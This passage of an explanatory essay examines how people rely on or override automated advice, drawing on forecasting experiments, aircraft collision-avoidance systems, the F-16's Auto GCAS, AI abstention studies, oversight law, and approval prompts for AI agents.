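- use the model but replace up to 10 of its 20 forecasts, or use none of them
- see every forecast and rely on it as much or as little as they liked

People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could change its forecasts, even within tight limits, and they forecast more accurately as a result. Their accuracy could have improved even if their changes made the model's forecasts worse, as earlier studies had found such changes often do. Someone who uses a slightly worse forecast may still do better than someone who ignores the model.

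Suppose that people working alone miss by 25 percentiles on average, and the model misses by 17.5. If 40 per cent of people use the model when they can't change its estimates, the average error is 22. If 75 per cent use it when they can, and their changes add 2 percentiles to its error, the average falls to 20.9. Allowing changes would raise the average error only if they added more than 3.5 percentiles to the model's error.

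A limit on the changes helps protect this gain, because someone who can move a forecast by only 10 percentiles can't make it worse by more than that. In a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were about as satisfied with limited adjustments as with unlimited ones, and the limits led to better forecasts in the long run, after people had received feedback. People also preferred to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them, so the wish to adjust is not specific to machines.

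Many dangerous decisions leave little room for adjustment. A judge must either detain a defendant or release him, and a pilot who climbs at half the rate that TCAS advises may still collide. An allowance of overrides, like the one that let participants replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, would suit such decisions better. But a nurse who has used up her allowance must still be able to stop a lethal dose. A hospital could let her exceed it and then review her overrides, though the experiment did not test this.

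### Other ways to make people use a machine

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effects from 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion. The average effect was a small 0.23. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who received a remedy would favour the algorithm more than one who did not about 56 per cent of the time. Remedies that changed the setting in which people used the algorithm worked better than average, with an effect of 0.55, or about 65 per cent of the time.

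Capogrosso and colleagues suggest further tests of two such remedies: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither helps people tell good advice from bad. If a hospital tells its doctors that their colleagues find a diagnostic program useful, they may follow it more often whether it is right or wrong.

The same problem applies to describing an algorithm as one that learns. Dietvorst had suspected that people would be more patient with such systems, and *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) supports him. In five studies of financial or healthcare tasks, with 1,167 participants, people used algorithms more if the algorithms were labelled as "learning". The label is useful information if the algorithm really is improving, but it would mislead people into trusting a system that stays the same from one year to the next.

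### Cutting needless warnings

People have a better reason to ignore a machine if most of its warnings are needless. Before the US Air Force gave the F-16 fighter an automatic system for avoiding the ground, engineers had fitted it with six different warning systems, but according to Air Force Magazine, the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Some warnings came so early that they annoyed pilots, who ignored them or switched the systems off. Others came in time but could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

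Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about drugs and other treatments. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ancker and colleagues on "alert fatigue", in which large numbers of recommendations make clinicians substantially less likely to accept them. Because overriding a needless alert is correct, a hospital can't tell from a high override rate alone whether doctors are rejecting good advice. It also needs to know how many of the overrides were appropriate.

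Removing alerts can protect more patients even if a few of the lost alerts were important. Suppose that a program gives 100 alerts, of which 10 matter, and doctors act on half of those 10. The hospital then removes the 60 alerts that seem least useful, including 1 that mattered. If doctors heed 80 per cent of the important alerts that remain, they act on about 7 of the 9. Doctors act on more important alerts than before as long as they heed more than 5/9 (about 56 per cent) of those that are left.

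Designers can also change the situation that sets off the warning. TCAS, for example, often tells pilots to level off when they are about to do so anyway. An engineer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that two simple types of encounter like this produced more than half of all resolution advisories in Europe. Pilots can avoid many of these advisories by approaching their assigned altitude more slowly, but they have to remember to.

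Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes an autopilot function that reduces vertical speed early for the pilots if a traffic advisory sounds when the aircraft is close to its assigned altitude. This makes a TCAS resolution advisory unnecessary, and the aircraft still levels off where the crew intended. The function seems to have few drawbacks, although pilots who receive fewer resolution advisories will also have less practice in following them.

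A warning has to come early enough for a person to understand it and respond. A machine that acts by itself can wait longer, and by then some apparent dangers will have disappeared. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* tested this in a simulation of European air traffic in 2011. With an autopilot that responded in two seconds instead of the five allowed for pilots, the collision avoidance system TCAS could issue its advisories three seconds later. Fewer aircraft received an advisory, partly because some that were about to level off had already done so.

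### An autopilot that follows collision advisories

Airbus also links TCAS to the autopilot. A traffic advisory from TCAS readies the link. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot flies at a vertical speed slightly beyond the minimum required. It starts to manoeuvre within three to five seconds, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, an aviation reference article. After the danger has passed, it guides the aircraft back towards its selected altitude. The crew can take over at any time and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

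In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft, Airbus found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91 per cent of resolution advisories. Advisories are rare, so this figure probably rests on few cases, only about 160 if the flights averaged eight hours and received advisories as often as those in the European radar study. Airbus also has an interest in showing that pilots like the function. Even so, 91 per cent is far above the 59 per cent of advisories that crews followed correctly in a 2021 EUROCONTROL study cited by Airbus, and it is evidence against the idea that pilots insist on flying the manoeuvre themselves.

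The autopilot may achieve much of this success because, when it is on and linked to TCAS, it follows TCAS instructions even if the crew does nothing. When pilots are flying by hand, hesitating means failing to follow them. Pilots can still override the autopilot, but they have to do so deliberately, so slow reactions no longer look like overrides.

The 2011 simulation shows how much those deliberate overrides affect collision risk. It measured the risk remaining with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it. When pilots flew every manoeuvre by hand and a fifth of them did not respond, the figure was 32.3 per cent. The table shows the results when every aircraft with TCAS had the automatic response and the autopilot manoeuvred at a quarter of the force of gravity.

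| Autopilot's delay | Risk left if pilots who ignored advisories still do | Risk left if every crew lets the autopilot respond |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 seconds | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% |

With a delay of four seconds, the risk falls by about 20 percentage points if every crew lets the autopilot respond, but by just over 1 point if the crews who used to ignore TCAS disconnect the autopilot. Nearly all the benefit comes from crews who would otherwise have done nothing. The simulation understates one advantage of the autopilot, because every simulated pilot who responded flew the manoeuvre perfectly, whereas nearly a third in the radar study responded too weakly.

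An autopilot that responds slowly to alerts from the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) would be worse than good pilots. With a seven-second delay, it reduced the risk only because it also responded for crews who would have ignored the alerts. The SESAR Joint Undertaking report recommends a delay of no more than four seconds, which is stricter than the three to five seconds in the reference article.

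IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, accepted this arrangement in principle, but its position paper *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014) called for a warning before any automatic manoeuvre and for pilots to be able to disengage the autopilot before or during it. It did not ask for pilots to approve each manoeuvre first. Approval would take time, and a pilot who froze would again leave the aircraft on a collision course.

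Airlines have been a bigger obstacle than their crews. In September 2021, only about a third of A320 and A330 aircraft had the function switched on, although some of the others already had the necessary equipment. Airlines may have worried about mixed fleets, since crews would have to know two procedures and check which one applied. Airbus replies that crews need both procedures anyway in case the function fails, and recommends that crews train for TCAS warnings at least every three years.

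Pilots need practice because they can lose their flying skills when an autopilot does the flying. A US safety group for private and other non-airline flying has warned that over-reliance on autopilot and declining hand-flying skills contribute to fatal crashes into the ground (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). A system that takes control for a few seconds in a rare emergency probably erodes skill less than one that flies most of the journey, but the pilot must still be able to take over if the emergency system fails.

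### Taking control at the last moment

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, leaves even less to the pilot. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot had become disoriented or had passed out in a hard turn. A warning is of no use to an unconscious pilot. The system therefore flies the aircraft itself, in several steps:

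1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, the system finds the aircraft's position and builds a profile of the highest ground ahead.
3. It constantly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover at that moment.
4. As the danger grows, two arrowheads move towards each other on the pilot's display, and a warning sounds.
5. If the recovery path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
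6. Once the aircraft is safe, the system returns control to the pilot.

The pilot can switch the system off. A conscious pilot can also help it by pulling harder, as the first pilot it saved did.

According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, the designers required the system to do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way and prevent collisions, in that order of importance. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because a system saves nobody while it is switched off. A system that could prevent 98 per cent of crashes would prevent only 49 per cent if pilots kept it off half the time. One that acted later and prevented 90 per cent would save far more lives if pilots always left it on.

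To find out how late the system could act, test pilots flew towards the ground at many angles and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the researchers tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Pilots did not want to come within about 1.5 seconds of the last point at which the aircraft could still recover.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that the system acts at this 1.5-second limit, while Air Force Magazine gives a later range of 0.25 to 0.8 seconds. Either way, it acts no earlier than a pilot would, so a pilot who is awake and aware of the ground should rarely notice it. A person could hardly respond to a warning in the time left.

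The designers based the system's timing on pilots' own judgement of when to pull up. The system waits until almost any pilot would already have acted, so pilots seldom have to choose between trusting it and trusting themselves. If it does act, the pilot has most likely lost consciousness, become disoriented or failed to see the ground, and the pilot's own judgement is least reliable in those situations.

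Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots with experience of the system. Its ability to avoid false alarms mattered most to their trust. They also valued its reliability, the arrowheads that showed when it was about to act, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training. In Koltai's account of the same research project, pilots said they trusted the system more because they respected the engineers who had built it.

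These were test pilots who had flown the system during its development, so they may have been more favourable than ordinary pilots. They also described resistance elsewhere in the Air Force, where some people believed that such crashes removed weak pilots and that good ones did not need the system. Its supporters had to present it as an advantage in combat as well as a safety measure. The resistance resembles the competition with machines that Beck and colleagues described, because accepting help becomes an admission of weakness.

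In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that the system had saved at least 13 airmen and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures but still describes installations in 2019 and 2020 as plans, so the true total may be higher. The Israeli air force will soon fit the system to its F-16s, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will install it on two more types of aircraft.

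Lockheed Martin helped to develop the system, so it is not a neutral judge, but at least one of the rescues is hard to dispute. A student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system began to pull up before he came round. The count of rescues leaves out needless activations and any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't show how often the system is right.

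A pilot who expects the system to save him may also fly closer to the ground. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the system as a combat tool, and that the arrowheads might help them do this by showing exactly how much room they have left. If enough pilots took greater risks, they would undo some of the system's safety gains.

Both Auto GCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS could take control from the pilot, with opposite results. MCAS acted on one faulty sensor and kept pushing the nose down, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals. Auto GCAS makes one familiar manoeuvre, then gives control back to a pilot who knows about the system and can switch it off. A needless pull-up usually does little harm, although Air Force Magazine notes that it could lead to a mid-air collision when other aircraft are close. A car that swerves needlessly on a busy road could kill someone,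 so the case for letting it override its driver depends much more on how rarely it makes that mistake.

### Withholding advice

A machine can report how confident it is, or give no advice when its confidence is low, which designers call abstention. Abstention helps only if the person handles those cases better than the machine would, and the machine's low confidence does not show that they will.

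Suppose again that a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases. It is right in 76 of 80 easy cases (95 per cent) and 14 of 20 hard ones (70 per cent), and it now abstains from the hard ones. If people follow it in the easy cases and are right in 80 per cent of the hard ones, the number of correct decisions rises to 92. But cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. If people are right in only 65 per cent of them, the number falls to 89, which is worse than if the machine had answered every time. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on systems that address this by advising only when they are likely to improve on the person's own judgement.

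People may also respond differently to a machine that does not always advise them. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, participants gave an answer, usually saw advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise them only when its advice was likely to help, and received none on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

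| Share who accepted the advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| **People who rated their financial skills highly** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to accept advice. The other participants became less willing, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance. Self-rated experts were only a quarter of the participants, so the two changes roughly cancel out over the whole sample. Wolczynski and colleagues explain the experts' response by suggesting that people who are confident in their own answers find it mentally tiring to keep weighing them against advice, and that abstention gives them a rest.

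The experiment shows how people react when an AI abstains, but it doesn't show whether abstention improves advice. The researchers chose at random which decisions the AI would skip, though participants believed there was a reason. On the decisions it skipped for one group, the AI told the other group to choose a different option that was as good as the best alternative. Some self-rated experts in that second group may have turned against the AI because it had corrected them for no reason. Accepting the advice on the last two decisions also made no difference for people who had already chosen a good option. In an exploratory analysis, however, self-rated experts who had seen the AI abstain accepted more of the advice that would improve their answers.

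Showing people the machine's confidence gives them more information than withholding its prediction, but they have to use it correctly. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw the AI's probability for each condition, and they became less accurate when that probability was in the uncertain range. They would have avoided that mistake if the AI had given no prediction in those cases. In a warning system, however, withholding output is dangerous because people may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, so a car should alert the driver when its sensors cannot detect the road clearly.

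### Asking for reasons and checking the results

When people override a machine, an organisation can usefully ask them which fact about the case the machine lacks, since such a fact is the best justification for an override. "The blood samples were swapped" would answer the question, but "I am not comfortable with this result" would not. Some good overrides will still be hard to explain. For example, an experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks ill before she can say why.

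Extra work also discourages people from correcting a machine, as the emissions experiment showed. A hospital that requires a written reason for each override may reduce good overrides along with bad ones. It is better to require the extra step for the more dangerous choice, whichever option the machine recommends. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating a call labelled "mandatory", but not to investigate a call with a low score.

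An organisation that records people's reasons for overriding an algorithm can test those reasons. If bail judges often detain people because they have no telephone number, a court can check whether released defendants without one are more likely to miss their hearings. If they are, the algorithm should probably take this into account; otherwise, judges should stop relying on it. Pooling cases from many judges will give the court an answer much sooner than studying one judge at a time.

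An auditor needs many cases to judge how well one person overrides a machine. In the earlier example, the machine was right in 90 of 100 cases and the person working with it in 80. If that person overrides at random, 31 per cent of the overrides will be right. To have a four-in-five chance of showing that fewer than half are right, the auditor would need to check about 50 overrides. For the same chance of showing that someone whose overrides are right 60 per cent of the time does better than half, the auditor would need about 190. A doctor who overrides the machine once a week would take nearly four years to make that many.

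The auditor must also know how each case turned out, and cannot know this when a judge has detained the defendant. Even with about 600 cases per judge on average, Angelova and colleagues could not sort individual judges with confidence. Counting overrides is easier but would not have separated the better judges from the weaker ones.

Deciding which types of case to give the machine alone is often more practical than ranking people. In the study of hotel reviews and birds, the AI was right about 73 per cent of each. People working with it were right about 69 per cent of the reviews and 90 per cent of the birds. With equal numbers of each, people working with the AI on everything would average 79.5 per cent. Giving the reviews to the AI alone would raise the average to 81.5 per cent. An organisation needs to repeat such comparisons, because a new version of the machine may do better on cases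 that people used to handle best.

### What the law asks of overseers

Laws on human oversight are mostly meant to stop people from following machines too readily. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, hiring and medicine. It requires these systems to be designed so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the systems safely. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as policing and hiring, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

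Article 14 names automation bias as a danger overseers should be aware of, but does not mention under-reliance. An overseer who understands a system well may be less likely to reject its correct advice, so the article could help with both over-reliance and under-reliance. However, a company could comply without checking whether its overseers' decisions were better than the machine's. Green's objection to oversight rules applies here, since the power to override a system does not show that anyone uses that power well.

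The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise that judgement by deciding where and when a missile-defence system may fire, then leave the system to respond to missiles that arrive too fast to consider one by one. Like a pilot who chooses to leave Auto GCAS on, the commander makes the important decision before the emergency begins.

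When there is time to think, deciding in advance gives a person less control than deciding at the time. An officer who authorises a system to attack certain targets cannot know who will be near them an hour later. Pope Leo's demand for informed and responsible oversight of the use of force is hard to meet unless someone can still call off the attack.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Some AI agents ask the user to approve each action, such as editing a file, running a command or sending a message, before they take it. In principle, this gives the user complete control. But if nearly all the actions are harmless, a user who is trying to finish a task will soon learn to approve them without reading, just as people learn to ignore frequent alarms.

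As with other kinds of oversight, a high approval rate does not prove this has happened. The developer needs to know how often users stop harmful actions, and could find out by adding harmless test requests that a careful user ought to refuse.

Whether a prompt is worthwhile depends on what the action could do. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, that users catch half of the harmful ones, and that each prompt costs 10 cents of their time. A prompt then prevents more harm than it costs only if

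1/1,000 × 1/2 × loss from a harmful action > $0.10,

which means a loss of more than $200. If constant prompts make users so inattentive that they catch only 1 harmful action in 20, the threshold rises to $2,000. Prompts about trivial actions therefore make the prompts about serious ones less useful.

An agent can make many changes without asking if it works on a copy of the user's files, because the user can discard the copy. Before it deletes the only copy of a database, makes a payment or sends a message, the agent should stop and wait for approval. A user who can only interrupt would have to be watching at the right moment, and many people use agents so that they can do something else. Unlike a pilot in the last second before a crash, the user can usually let a payment wait until they have read the request.
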